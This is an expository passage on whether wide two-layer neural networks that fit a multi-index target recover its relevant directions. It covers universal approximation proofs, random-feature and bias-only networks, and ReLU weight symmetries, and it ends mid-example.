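# Universal approximation and feature learning: whether wide neural networks find the directions a target depends on

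## Targets that depend on a few directions, and what it means to recover them

Feature learning is the process by which a machine-learning model finds, from examples, the properties of its input that matter for the quantity it has to predict. Neural networks, the best-known models that do this, take in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and return a prediction. Training adjusts a network's internal weights until its predictions match the examples. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with enough neurons can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. The theorem alone does not imply that a large network with a good fit has found what the function depends on. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, remarked that although neural networks are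 universal approximators, little was known about how best to train them, or how many neurons and examples a given class of functions requires.

Functions of many variables that depend on only a few combinations of them let us test the inference cleanly. General-purpose regression on d variables can need a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) describes a method that uses a rough first estimate of the relevant combinations, so that the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of combinations instead of with d.

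### The network and the target

The simplest network that can approximate any continuous function has one hidden layer. It computes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to m.

Here x is an input with d coordinates. Each of the m hidden neurons takes the inner product of x with its own vector w_j, adds a constant b_j (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, for example max(0, t). The network's width is m. The vectors w_j are the inner weights, and each one sets the direction in input space that its neuron responds to. The numbers a_j form the readout, which adds the neurons' outputs.

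Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent: compute how the average error on the examples changes with each weight, move every weight a little way downhill, repeat. For the squared error on n examples (x_i, y_i), one step with step size η changes an inner weight by

−η (2/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) a_j σ′(w_j·x_i + b_j) x_i,

where σ′ is the slope of σ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, write the gradient in the same form for a general loss. What matters is the last factor. The change in w_j is a weighted sum of the training inputs themselves. Suppose the inputs have no preferred direction and the network's output is still close to zero. Then the terms of the sum average out in every direction except those on which y depends and the one in which w_j already points, up to noise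 from the finite number of examples. Gradient descent can therefore turn a neuron toward the directions that matter. A step on the readout makes a neuron count for more or less and leaves its direction alone.

The targets in question have the form

f*(x) = h(Ux),

where U is a matrix with r rows and d columns, r is much smaller than d, and the rows are perpendicular unit vectors. The matrix reduces x to r numbers, and the link function h turns those numbers into the target value. Statisticians call this a multi-index model, or a single-index model when r = 1. Most of the theory takes the inputs to be standard Gaussian, with every coordinate an independent normal variable of mean 0 and variance 1. The cloud of inputs then looks the same from every side, and nothing short of the target values can reveal which directions are special.

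Take d = 1000 and f*(x) = x₁x₂. The obvious description has the first two coordinate axes as the rows of U and the link function h(z₁, z₂) = z₁z₂. We can also turn the axes by 45 degrees and use z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with the link function ½(z₁² − z₂²), which again equals x₁x₂ for every x. In general, for any rotation R of the r-dimensional space, replacing U by RU and h(z) by h(Rᵀz) leaves the target unchanged, so the descriptions cannot be distinguished from any amount of data. The goal is therefore to recover the r-dimensional subspace that the rows span, which is the same for all these descriptions and is a plane in this example. It is called the central subspace, and the directions inside it are the relevant directions. The component of the input orthogonal to this subspace has no effect on the target.

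The subspace is unique if two conditions hold. First, r must be as small as possible, since x₁x₂ is also a function of x₁, x₂ and x₃. Second, the inputs must vary enough to tell the directions apart. If x₂ equaled x₁ in every example, the target x₁ would also be a function of x₂ alone, so the axis it depended on would be ambiguous. Bruna and Hsu note that an open and convex set of possible inputs is enough to rule this out, and Gaussian inputs satisfy that condition.

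Statisticians looked for this subspace before neural network researchers did, and called the problem sufficient dimension reduction. *Testing predictor contributions in sufficient dimension reduction* (2004) describes the goal as replacing the predictors with a projection "without loss of information". Ker-Chau Li proposed the first method, sliced inverse regression, in 1991. It uses the distribution of x given y, because with Gaussian inputs the average of x given y can vary only within the relevant subspace. According to *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018), R. Dennis Cook defined the central subspace in 1994 as the intersection of all the subspaces that lose no information. The central subspace preserves the whole distribution of y given x, while the central mean subspace, which may be smaller, preserves only the average of y given x. For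 example, if y is x₁ plus noise whose size depends on x₂, the average depends only on x₁, but the distribution depends on both x₁ and x₂. The two subspaces coincide when the target has no noise or the noise is independent of the input.

### Three places to look for the directions

The claim that a trained network "has" the relevant directions is ambiguous, because we could look for them in at least three objects.

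One is the fitted function f, regardless of how the network computes it. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes of f at x along each coordinate. By the chain rule, the gradient of the target is ∇f*(x) = Uᵀ∇h(Ux), a combination of the rows of U, so it lies in the central subspace at every x. To gather up these gradients one forms the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, the d-by-d matrix

M = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ],

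where E is the average over inputs. For a unit vector v, the number vᵀMv is the mean squared slope of f along v. The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the input directions to which f is most sensitive. For the target itself M equals Uᵀ E[∇h ∇hᵀ] U, and its r eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the central subspace.

For example, if f*(x) = x₁², the gradient is (2x₁, 0, …, 0), and its outer product with itself has 4x₁² in the first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. Since x₁² averages 1 under standard Gaussian inputs, the AGOP has a 4 in that entry and zeros elsewhere. Its only nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to the first coordinate axis, the direction the target depends on. The average gradient would miss this direction because 2x₁ averages to zero. For x₁x₂, the AGOP has a 1 in each of the first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. Because these two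 eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular vectors in the plane can serve as eigenvectors, which is the same rotation ambiguity as before.

A fitted network never matches the target exactly, so its AGOP generally has d nonzero eigenvalues. The span of the top r eigenvectors then serves as the estimate of the central subspace. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate for a kernel method (regression on a fixed set of features) rather than a network. The estimate is appealing because it can be computed for both, since it requires only the predictor's gradients and no knowledge of its internal structure.

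Recovery can also be measured from the inner weights. For a single neuron, the natural measure is the overlap ‖Uw_j‖/‖w_j‖, the length of w_j's projection onto the central subspace divided by the length of w_j. The overlap is 1 when the neuron responds only to relevant directions. For a random vector it is about √(r/d), or 0.045 with two relevant directions in 1000 dimensions.

Principal angles measure how far an estimated subspace is from the true one. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle, up to the r-th, is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the pairs already chosen. For example, the plane spanned by axes 1 and 2 and the plane spanned by axes 1 and 3 have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, because they share axis 1 and their remaining axes are perpendicular. The largest angle is zero only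 when the subspaces coincide, so theorems usually bound that angle.

Bruna and Hsu suggest the span of the first-layer weights as a natural proxy for the central subspace. But in a wide network, d or more random vectors almost surely span the entire d-dimensional input space, so their span contains the central subspace even before training. Xu and Yu (2024) illustrate this difficulty in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*. They trained networks on a noisy cubic function of one combination of ten inputs, x₁ − 2x₂, and forced the first layer through a bottleneck of q dimensions, with q from 1 to 10. The true direction lay almost inside the span of the bottleneck for every q, but at q = 10 this is automatic. They also reported that the leading eigenvector of the weights' Gram matrix lined up closely with the true direction at every q, which is more informative.

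With the inner weights as the rows of a matrix W, that Gram matrix is WᵀW, and vᵀWᵀWv is the total squared weight that the neurons place on direction v. In a wide network at random initialization, this total is nearly the same for all directions. If the weights have found the central subspace, r eigenvalues stand out from the rest, and their eigenvectors span that subspace. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, examined the diagonal of this matrix in networks trained to detect glasses in images of faces. After training, the diagonal showed a pattern in the shape of glasses. They also trained a second network with its first layer fixed at its random initial values, which left the matrix unchanged. This network fitted the training images equally well but did markedly worse on new ones.

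The remaining object is the hidden representation, the list of the m neurons' outputs for a given input. Individual entries mean little because renumbering the neurons reorders them without changing anything else. Researchers therefore study the geometry of the representations by tabulating the inner product for every pair of inputs in a set. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, call this table the representational similarity matrix and write it HᵀH, where the columns of H are the hidden representations. In this sense, a network has recovered the relevant directions if the inner product for any two inputs x and x′ depends only on Ux and Ux′.

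For the target x₁², such a network gives the same hidden representation to any two inputs that share their first coordinate, however much they differ in the other 999. In a wide network with random weights, the similarity between two hidden representations depends instead on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them in the full space. Two independent Gaussian inputs in 1000 dimensions have nearly equal lengths and a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, whatever their first coordinates, so the representations of almost all pairs are about equally dissimilar.

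Without the nonlinearity σ and the biases, the hidden similarity of x and x′ would be xᵀWᵀWx′, so the Gram matrix WᵀW would determine the geometry of the hidden representation. With them, the geometry is less closely tied to WᵀW, so the representation has to be measured separately. Knowing that two networks compute the same function isn't enough either, because the same function can arise from different hidden representations, as Braun and colleagues proved for linear networks.

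### How much recovery, and of what

Theorems use the word "recovery" for guarantees of different strengths. The most common is weak recovery, which means that the estimate's overlap with the relevant directions stays above some positive constant as the dimension d grows. This is better than chance, because a random unit vector has an overlap of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, which shrinks to zero as d grows. But the estimate can still be far off, since an overlap of 0.1 satisfies the definition and leaves it 84 degrees from the truth. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) counts a simulation run as a success when the correlation exceeds one half, which corresponds to an angle of less than 60 degrees.

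A stronger guarantee than weak recovery is that the angle between the learned and true directions tends to zero. *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) describes weak recovery of the subspace as a natural first stage of feature learning. The proof in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) has a separate second phase, in which the overlap increases steadily to one after leaving the neighborhood of zero. The second phase follows from the first in that model, but a weak-recovery theorem does not by itself guarantee it in other models.

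Definitions of recovery differ in how many directions a network must find. Bruna and Hsu define weak recovery by the worst-recovered direction in the subspace, so all r directions must be recovered better than chance. Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, require only that at least one learned weight align with one of the target's directions. For the target x₁² + ½x₂², which Zhang and colleagues use, up to scale, in a simulation, a network whose neurons all point along the first axis meets the single-direction criterion but cannot fit the ½x₂² term, which accounts for a fifth of the target's variance. Zhang and colleagues therefore first prove that the network recovers the entire span, and then that the readout can fit the target.

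Recovering the subspace is different from recovering the individual vectors that generated it. Theorists often build the target from a second, smaller network, the teacher, with inner weights w*₁, …, w*_r and a common link function applied to each projection. The trained network's neurons may then match the teacher's one by one, because the rotation ambiguity relied on the freedom to change h, and a teacher of known form removes some of that freedom. The sum x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ is a sum of fourth powers along these two axes and along no other perpendicular pair in the plane, so the teacher's neurons are identifiable, up to sign and order. The sum x₁² + x₂² is the squared length of the projection onto the plane and looks the same along every perpendicular pair. Waber and colleagues therefore aim to recover only the subspace when the link is purely quadratic, since single directions are in general not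 identifiable in that case. They aim to recover a teacher direction for polynomial links whose Hermite expansion, a series in polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs, starts at degree three or higher. The subspace is enough for prediction, because it reduces the problem to fitting a function of r variables. Matching single neurons matters to someone who wants to interpret each one.

We can now state exactly what it would mean for a wide network to find the directions its target depends on. Let the target be f*(x) = h(Ux), and let a network of width m have a good functional fit, meaning that its mean squared distance from the target over fresh inputs is at most some small ε. We can ask whether the top r eigenvectors of the network's AGOP make an angle with the central subspace that goes to zero with ε, whether the top r eigenvectors of WᵀW do the same, and whether the similarity of two hidden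 representations comes to depend only on Ux and Ux′. The answer to each question depends on whether we ask it about every network with that fit, about the network that gradient descent reaches from a random start as m grows, or only about the existence of some such network, which is what the universal approximation theorem concerns.

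## What the universal approximation theorem proves

In the late 1980s several researchers proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. The best-known proof is in Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989). It covers inputs x in the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and assumes that the activation function σ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that σ(t) tends to 1 as t goes to plus infinity and to 0 as t goes to minus infinity. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the usual example.

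### The order of the quantifiers

By the theorem, for every continuous function f on the cube and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a width m, inner weights w_j, biases b_j and readout weights a_j such that the network's output G(x) satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

The theorem guarantees a network for each target f and tolerance, but the network's width and weights may depend on both, and the theorem sets no upper limit on either the width or the weights. A tolerance of 0.01 may need vastly more neurons than a tolerance of 0.1, with entirely different weights. The theorem therefore guarantees no particular accuracy for a network whose width is fixed before training. Cybenko acknowledged at the end of the paper that it had "focused only on existence", and suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The theorem also doesn't involve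 training data, since it assumes that f is known at every point of the cube.

The same holds for classification. Suppose we divide the cube into finitely many numbered regions and want a network to output the number of the region containing x. Cybenko showed that some network gets this nearly right except on a set of points whose volume is as small as we like. The result doesn't specify where those points lie.

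### A proof that never builds a network

Cybenko argued by contradiction. Let S be the set of functions that networks of this form can compute, at any width. Adding two networks gives a wider network, and rescaling a readout gives another network, so S is a linear space. Suppose S does not come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on the cube.

Two standard theorems of functional analysis then apply. In three-dimensional space, a plane through the origin has a nonzero vector perpendicular to it. The Hahn–Banach theorem provides the counterpart for spaces of functions: a linear rule L that assigns a number to every continuous function, gives zero for everything in S, and is not zero for all functions. The Riesz representation theorem adds that L must be integration against some finite signed measure μ, which we can picture as a spread of mass over the cube, with negative mass allowed.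 A single neuron is itself a member of S, so

∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every w and every b.

If the theorem were false, there would be a nonzero signed measure against which every neuron's output integrates to zero. The rest of the proof shows that no such measure exists when the neurons are sigmoidal.

Replacing w·x + b by λ(w·x + b) + c makes a neuron steeper as λ grows. In the limit of infinite λ, its output tends to 1 where w·x + b > 0 and to 0 where w·x + b < 0, and it stays at σ(c) on the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. The integral is zero for every λ and c, so in the limit the mass of the half-space w·x + b > 0 plus σ(c) times the mass of the hyperplane is zero for every c. As c goes to minus infinity, the second term vanishes, so the half-space has mass zero, and therefore the hyperplane does too.

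This would finish the proof if μ were a positive measure, but signed mass could still cancel within each half-space. A slab between two parallel hyperplanes is the difference of two half-spaces, so its mass is also zero. Step functions that are constant on slabs approximate any bounded function of the single projection w·x, including cos(w·x) and sin(w·x), so the integrals of these two functions against μ are zero. Those integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ at w, which is therefore zero for every w. Only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that is zero everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that μ was nonzero.

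None of these steps uses the target f. The argument is about the set S as a whole and never produces a weight vector for a particular function. It uses half-spaces facing in every direction, whatever the target is. The proof is the same for x₁² in 1000 dimensions as for a function that depends on all 1000 coordinates, so it can't contain any information about which directions the target depends on.

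Other proofs construct the network. Cybenko mentions one by Carroll and Dickinson, based on the Radon transform, and a simpler one by Jones. Such a construction requires complete knowledge of f and produces one network that closely approximates it. Other networks that closely approximate f may not resemble the constructed one, and gradient descent on a finite set of examples may not reach that network.

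### Which activation functions work

Later work removed most of the conditions on σ. Hornik (1991) showed in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* that any continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation gives uniform approximation on every closed, bounded set of inputs. If the error is instead averaged over random inputs, the activation need not be continuous. This second version matches the definition of functional fit used here because it covers mean squared error under Gaussian inputs, which are unbounded. Hornik also showed that networks with smooth activations can approximate a function's derivatives along with its values. The proof again uses the Hahn–Banach theorem. Its main new step shows that if σ is bounded and nonconstant, then for every nonzero signed measure, some choice of weights and bias gives a neuron whose integral against that measure is nonzero.

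Hornik concluded that the layered architecture, rather than any special activation, gives networks the potential to be "universal learning machines". The phrase is unfortunate, because the theorem doesn't involve learning. Hornik is more careful at the end of the paper, where he warns that activations covered by the theorem may not perform equally well in actual learning problems.

The popular activation max(0, t) does not meet these conditions because it is unbounded, but the difference max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) does. This difference is zero for negative t, rises to 1 at t = 1 and stays there, so it is a continuous sigmoidal function. Two neurons with the same inner weights and different biases can produce it. Cybenko's theorem therefore applies to networks with max(0, t) if the width is doubled.

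Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, under mild regularity conditions, a network with one hidden layer is a universal approximator if and only if its activation is not a polynomial. A polynomial activation σ of degree k fails because every neuron computes a polynomial in x of degree at most k, and the sum of any number of such neurons is also a polynomial of degree at most k.

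For the other half, suppose first that σ is smooth and the input is a single number t. As h shrinks to zero,

[σ(b + ht) − 2σ(b) + σ(b − ht)] / h² tends to σ″(b) t².

The left side is a network with three neurons, whose inner weights are h, 0 and −h. If σ″(b) is not zero, this network can approximate t² to any accuracy. Higher differences give the higher powers of t in the same way, because for each k, a smooth function that isn't a polynomial has a nonzero k-th derivative at some point. Polynomials can approximate every continuous function on an interval, so the networks can too. For inputs with many coordinates, Leshno and colleagues use the fact that sums of functions of single projections w·x can approximate any continuous function of x.

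This argument is more explicit than Cybenko's, but the resulting weights would not ordinarily be called features. The inner weights are almost zero, and the readout weights are of order 1/h² and almost cancel. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper "does not concern learning". They also point out that biases can be necessary. Without them, a network of sine neurons computes only odd functions, and no odd function is close to the cosine on the interval from −1 to 1.

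### From a good fit to the right directions

The inference from universality to feature learning is tempting because each step looks harmless. Written out, it has four premises:

1. For any continuous target and any tolerance, some sufficiently wide network matches the target to within that tolerance.
2. The target f*(x) = h(Ux) depends on only r directions.
3. Any network that matches the target closely must compute through those r directions.
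4. The network that training produces is the close network whose existence premise 1 asserts.

It would follow that a wide trained network computes through the relevant directions.

Premise 1 is the universal approximation theorem, and premise 2 is true by our choice of target. The theorem does not support premise 4. Training starts from random weights at a fixed width, uses a finite number of examples, and changes the weights in small downhill steps. Even if a good network of that width exists, gradient descent may end at a worse one.

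We can repair premise 4 by testing the trained network on fresh inputs. If its error is small, we know that it is a close network. But then the argument no longer needs the theorem, which we used only to show that a close network exists. The conclusion now depends entirely on premise 3.

A weak form of premise 3 is true. If every inner weight were perpendicular to a relevant direction v, moving the input along v would leave the network's output unchanged, and the network could not match a target that varies along v. Some neurons must therefore have a nonzero component along v. But in a random network almost every neuron has one before training, so we can't infer anything from this condition about what training has found.

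Stronger forms fail for the inner weights, and a proposition by Leshno and colleagues shows how badly. Choose a set A of directions and allow only neurons whose inner weights are multiples of vectors in A. With any non-polynomial activation, such networks are still universal if and only if no homogeneous polynomial, other than zero itself, vanishes on all of A. (A polynomial is homogeneous if all its terms have the same degree, like w₁² − w₂².)

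Now let A be the set of unit vectors within one degree of the second coordinate axis. A polynomial that vanishes on a cone of positive width vanishes everywhere, so the condition holds. Networks whose neurons all point within one degree of the second axis can therefore approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, including x₁², which depends only on the first coordinate.

An identity shows how this is possible. Let δ be the tangent of one degree, about 0.0175. Then

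x₁² = [(x₂ + δx₁)² − 2x₂² + (x₂ − δx₁)²] / (2δ²).

Each square on the right is a function of one projection, and a group of neurons that share that direction can approximate it. The three directions lie at most one degree from the second axis. Each of these neurons has a smaller overlap with the relevant direction (at most 0.0175) than a typical random vector in 1000 dimensions (about 0.03). The leading eigenvector of the Gram matrix WᵀW is at least 89 degrees from the relevant direction. The factor 1/(2δ²) in the readout is about 1,640 and magnifies every error in the three squares, so the neurons must approximate the squares very finely. The universal approximation theorem allows this because it limits neither the width nor the size of the weights.

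Premise 3 is about *any* close network, so one exception refutes it, even if no sensible training procedure would produce that network. A weaker premise would cover only networks that somebody might actually use. We can test that version with networks whose directions are random and frozen.

The theorem still shows that the architecture does not rule out a good solution. By contrast, a network with activation t² cannot approximate x₁³ at any width. For a target h(Ux), the theorem also implies that a good solution with the right directions exists. Applying it to the link function h, which takes only r numbers as input, gives a network Σ_j a_j σ(v_j·z + b_j) close to h(z). Substituting z = Ux makes the inner weights w_j = Uᵀv_j, which all lie in the central subspace. For a given range of z, the width depends on h and the tolerance but not on d.

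This network is also likely to be far smaller than one built without knowing the directions. Leshno and colleagues split approximation into two tasks, first writing the target as a sum of functions of single projections and then approximating each of those functions with neurons. They remark that the first task seems to be harder. A single-index target needs only one projection, so knowing the relevant direction would remove the harder task, but the theorem gives no way to find that direction.

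### Fitting with frozen random directions

The inner weights and biases of a random-feature network are drawn from a fixed probability distribution that does not depend on the target. Training adjusts only the readout. Since the readout enters linearly, this is ordinary linear regression on the outputs of the hidden neurons. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht developed the method in 2007 and 2008 as a faster substitute for kernel methods.

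*Approximation Bounds for Random Neural Networks and Reservoir Systems* (Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) explains how networks with random inner weights grew out of earlier theory. Andrew Barron had proved that a network with m neurons can approximate a sufficiently regular function with an error of order 1/√m. His proof drew the inner weights at random from a distribution that depended on the target, so drawing them required knowing the target. Rahimi and Recht instead drew the weights from a known distribution and obtained the same rate for a class of functions that depends on that distribution. The class is dense in the larger space they considered, meaning that its members come arbitrarily close to any function in that space.

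The readout makes up for drawing from the wrong distribution. Suppose we can write the target as a weighted integral over all possible neurons,

f*(x) = ∫ π(w, b) σ(w·x + b) dw db,

where the function π gives each neuron its weight and may be negative. Draw m neurons independently from a density p that is positive wherever π is nonzero, and set

a_j = π(w_j, b_j) / (m p(w_j, b_j)).

The expected output of the network at x is then exactly f*(x), because the factor p in the expectation cancels the p in the denominator. As long as the ratio π/p does not vary too wildly, the random deviation shrinks like 1/√m. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Gonon and colleagues proved that sufficiently smooth targets have such a representation for neurons with activation max(0, t), even when the draw is uniform over a bounded region. (The constant in front of 1/√m can be enormous in high dimensions.)

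*Universal Approximation Property of Banach Space-Valued Random Feature Models* (Neufeld and Schmocker, 2023) proves a more general theorem. If the activation is not a polynomial and the random draw has a positive chance of landing near every pair of inner weights and bias, random networks with a trained readout can approximate any function in a wide range of function spaces, with the error averaged over the random draw. These spaces include functions of unbounded inputs under mean squared error, so the theorem applies to Gaussian inputs.

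*On high probability of universal approximation in random basis expansions* (2026) gives a more elementary proof. The proof starts from a network with q neurons that closely approximates the target, which the classical theorem provides. Neurons with nearly equal weights compute nearly equal functions on a bounded region, so each of the q neurons has a small neighborhood of acceptable substitutes. A random draw lands in any given neighborhood with probability at least some v > 0, so after m draws the chance that some neighborhood is still empty is at most q(1 − v)^m, which goes to zero as m grows. Once every neighborhood contains a draw, the proof gives one substitute from each the readout weight of the neuron it replaces and sets all other readout weights to zero.

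In this proof, if the original network uses only relevant directions, the neurons with nonzero readout weights point in nearly those directions too. One could object that choosing the readout weights therefore selects the relevant directions, which would make premise 3 true for those neurons.

That is a fair description of this one construction, but a good fit doesn't depend on it. Neufeld and Schmocker prove their result for any family of neurons whose sums can approximate every function in the space, provided that the random draw can land near every member of the family. The proposition of Leshno and colleagues implies that the neurons within one degree of the second axis form such a family on a bounded region. We can therefore draw all the neurons at random from that narrow cone, freeze them, train only the readout, and still approximate x₁² as closely as we like, even though the readout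 has no neurons near the first axis to select.

Some frozen random layers do fail. Suppose each neuron's inner weights have equal size and random signs, so that w_j = λ_j(±1, …, ±1). The homogeneous polynomial w₁² − w₂² then vanishes on every w_j. If σ is smooth, the second derivatives of a neuron's output with respect to x₁ and x₂ both equal λ_j²σ″, so they are also equal for any weighted sum of such neurons. For the target x₁² they are 2 and 0, so no width or choice of readout can produce a close match. The directions have to be varied enough, but they don't have to favor the ones the target depends on.

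A close fit is therefore little evidence about the hidden layer of a random-feature network. The inner weights are independent of the target, and training changes only the readout, which comes after the hidden layer, so WᵀW and the similarities between hidden representations stay the same. The same frozen layer can be used to fit x₁², x₂² or a function of all 1000 coordinates, with a different readout for each, so we can't tell from the layer which of these targets the network fits. The gradients of the fitted function can differ between targets because they also depend on the readout.

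Frozen features can still be worse than learned ones when data are limited, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues found when they tested their frozen network on new images of faces.

### Training only the biases

The readout can be frozen as well. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) drew all the inner and readout weights at random and trained only the biases. A bias moves the threshold at which a neuron starts to respond, but it cannot change the neuron's direction or its readout weight.

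Williams and colleagues proved that networks with random weights are also universal if their biases can be chosen freely. For every continuous target on a closed, bounded region, every tolerance ε and every failure probability δ, there is a width at which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random weights, some choice of biases brings the error below ε. The activation must be continuous and equal to zero below some threshold, as max(0, t) is. Networks using it must also remain universal when every parameter stays within a fixed bound γ, because the random weights come from a bounded interval.

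A scaling argument shows that the activation max(0, t) meets that last condition. For positive α, max(0, αt) equals α max(0, t). Dividing a network's inner weights, biases and readout weights by a whole number α therefore divides its output by α², and using α² copies of every neuron restores the original function. Adding neurons in this way lets any network compute the same function with smaller weights.

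The main proof starts from a small network that is close to the target and has weights within the bound. With high probability, a very wide random layer contains a near-copy of each of the small network's neurons, this time with matching readout weights as well. Setting the biases of all the other neurons low enough makes them output zero for every input in the region, which leaves a near-copy of the small network. The argument is closely related to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that a large enough random network already contains a good smaller network, which one can expose by deleting the rest.

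This proof gives impractically large widths. To match a network with one input, three hidden neurons and one output, with an error of 0.05 in each parameter and a 10 percent chance of failure, the bound gives a width of 8.34 × 10¹² hidden neurons. Williams and colleagues call the bound very weak and treat the theorem only as an existence result.

In practice far fewer neurons were enough. The experiments used networks with 32,000 hidden neurons on seven image-classification tasks: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (classical Japanese characters), and four MNIST-style datasets of Ethiopic, Vai, Osmanya and Kannada characters. Each task was to sort grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes. The random weights were the same for all seven tasks, and only the biases differed. The bias-only network had 32,000 trained parameters, compared with about 25 million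 for a fully trained network of the same size. Its accuracy was similar on most tasks and significantly worse only on KMNIST.

In a separate experiment on Fashion-MNIST, Williams and colleagues compared bias-only networks with fully trained networks that had the same number of trained parameters. The bias-only networks did better at very low parameter counts and slightly worse at large ones. The researchers suggest that standard training methods may suit weights better than biases, or that the hidden layer may still have been too narrow. With equal parameter counts, the bias-only network has far more hidden neurons, because it trains only one parameter per neuron, while a fully trained network on these images trains 795 (784 inner weights, a bias and ten readout weights). At large sizes, then, training the weights made up for having several hundred times fewer neurons.

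These experiments count against the conclusion of the four-premise argument as well as premise 3. Gradient descent trained these wide networks to good accuracy with their inner weights frozen at their random initial values, so the conclusion is false for them if we look for the directions in WᵀW. However, the experimenters imposed the freezing, and ordinary training can move the weights. No one knows the relevant directions for these image tasks, or whether a few directions are enough, so the accuracies measure how well the networks fit, not whether they found the directions.

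Chance alignment is also a poor explanation for the success. Among 32,000 random directions in 784 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction is typically still about 81 degrees away from it (a cosine of about 0.15). If a few particular directions matter for one of these tasks, the network had hardly any neurons pointing near them and must have combined many weakly aligned ones.

Training changed the hidden representation but not the inner weights. Williams and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output varied across the test images of each task, and found groups of neurons that were active mainly for one task. Neurons with higher biases tended to vary more, as expected if training had silenced the others with low biases.

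They also compared bias training with a method that leaves the biases at their random values and learns only which neurons to switch off. Both methods started from the same 10,000 neurons with the same frozen weights and were trained on MNIST. Bias training reached 93.4 percent test accuracy and switching reached 91.9 percent. The switching method kept about 4,500 neurons, while about 6,200 neurons varied appreciably across images after bias training. Among the neurons active under both methods, the correlation between the two sets of variances was only 0.50, so the networks learned noticeably different hidden representations despite having identical inner weights and similar accuracy.

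## One function, many hidden representations

Networks that approximate x₁² with every neuron within one degree of the second axis need very large readout weights, and in general they fit only approximately. One might hope that the right directions return once the fit is exact and the weights have ordinary sizes. But setting δ = 1 in the identity behind those networks gives

x₁² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)² − x₂²,

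which holds for every x. A network with the activation t² computes the right-hand side exactly with three hidden neurons. Their inner weights are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), and their readout weights are ½, ½ and −1.

The fitted function is x₁², so the top eigenvector of its AGOP lies along the first axis. For the inner weights W, the diagonal entries of WᵀW are the total squared weights on each axis, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for the first and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the second. The off-diagonal entries are 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The top eigenvector of WᵀW therefore lies along the second axis, even though the function does not vary in that direction.

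The top eigenvector stays closer to the second axis than to the first however we rescale the neurons. Multiplying a neuron's inner weights by c and dividing its readout weight by c² leaves the function unchanged, so we can choose any scales c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the three neurons. The diagonal entries then become c₁² + c₂² and c₁² + c₂² + c₃², and the second is always larger.

The hidden representation also depends on x₂. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 2) share their first coordinate, and the network returns 1 for both, but their hidden activities are (1, 1, 0) and (9, 1, 4). The first representation has an inner product of 2 with itself and 10 with the second. If the representation depended only on x₁, these would be equal. All three neurons depend on x₂, and its effect cancels only in the readout.

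### Six neurons that add up to zero

Networks with the activation t² are not universal approximators, so the example might seem special to them. The activation max(0, t), usually called ReLU (for rectified linear unit), allows the same thing because

ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t.

We can add six neurons to any ReLU network without changing its output. Their weights come from three vectors that do not all lie on one line and satisfy v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. Each vector v_i gets two neurons, ReLU(v_i·x) with readout weight 1 and ReLU(−v_i·x) with readout weight −1. Each pair contributes v_i·x, so the six neurons together contribute (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)·x, which is zero for every x.

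Suppose the three vectors have length s and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane of irrelevant directions. The six neurons then add 3s² to the total squared weight on every direction in that plane. If s is large enough, the top two eigenvectors of WᵀW lie in the plane, whatever directions the original neurons had. No two of the six neurons point the same way, so a search for duplicate neurons would not find this redundancy.

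Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that the identity above is the only source of non-obvious ways to change the weights of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without changing its function. The obvious ways are to reorder neurons, or to multiply a neuron's inner weights and bias by a positive number and divide its readout weight by the same number. We can also merge neurons that have the same direction and threshold, replace a neuron whose inner weights are all zero with a constant, or change the inner weights of a neuron whose readout weight is zero.

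One of Ramakrishnan's examples needs only three neurons. The networks

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

and

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

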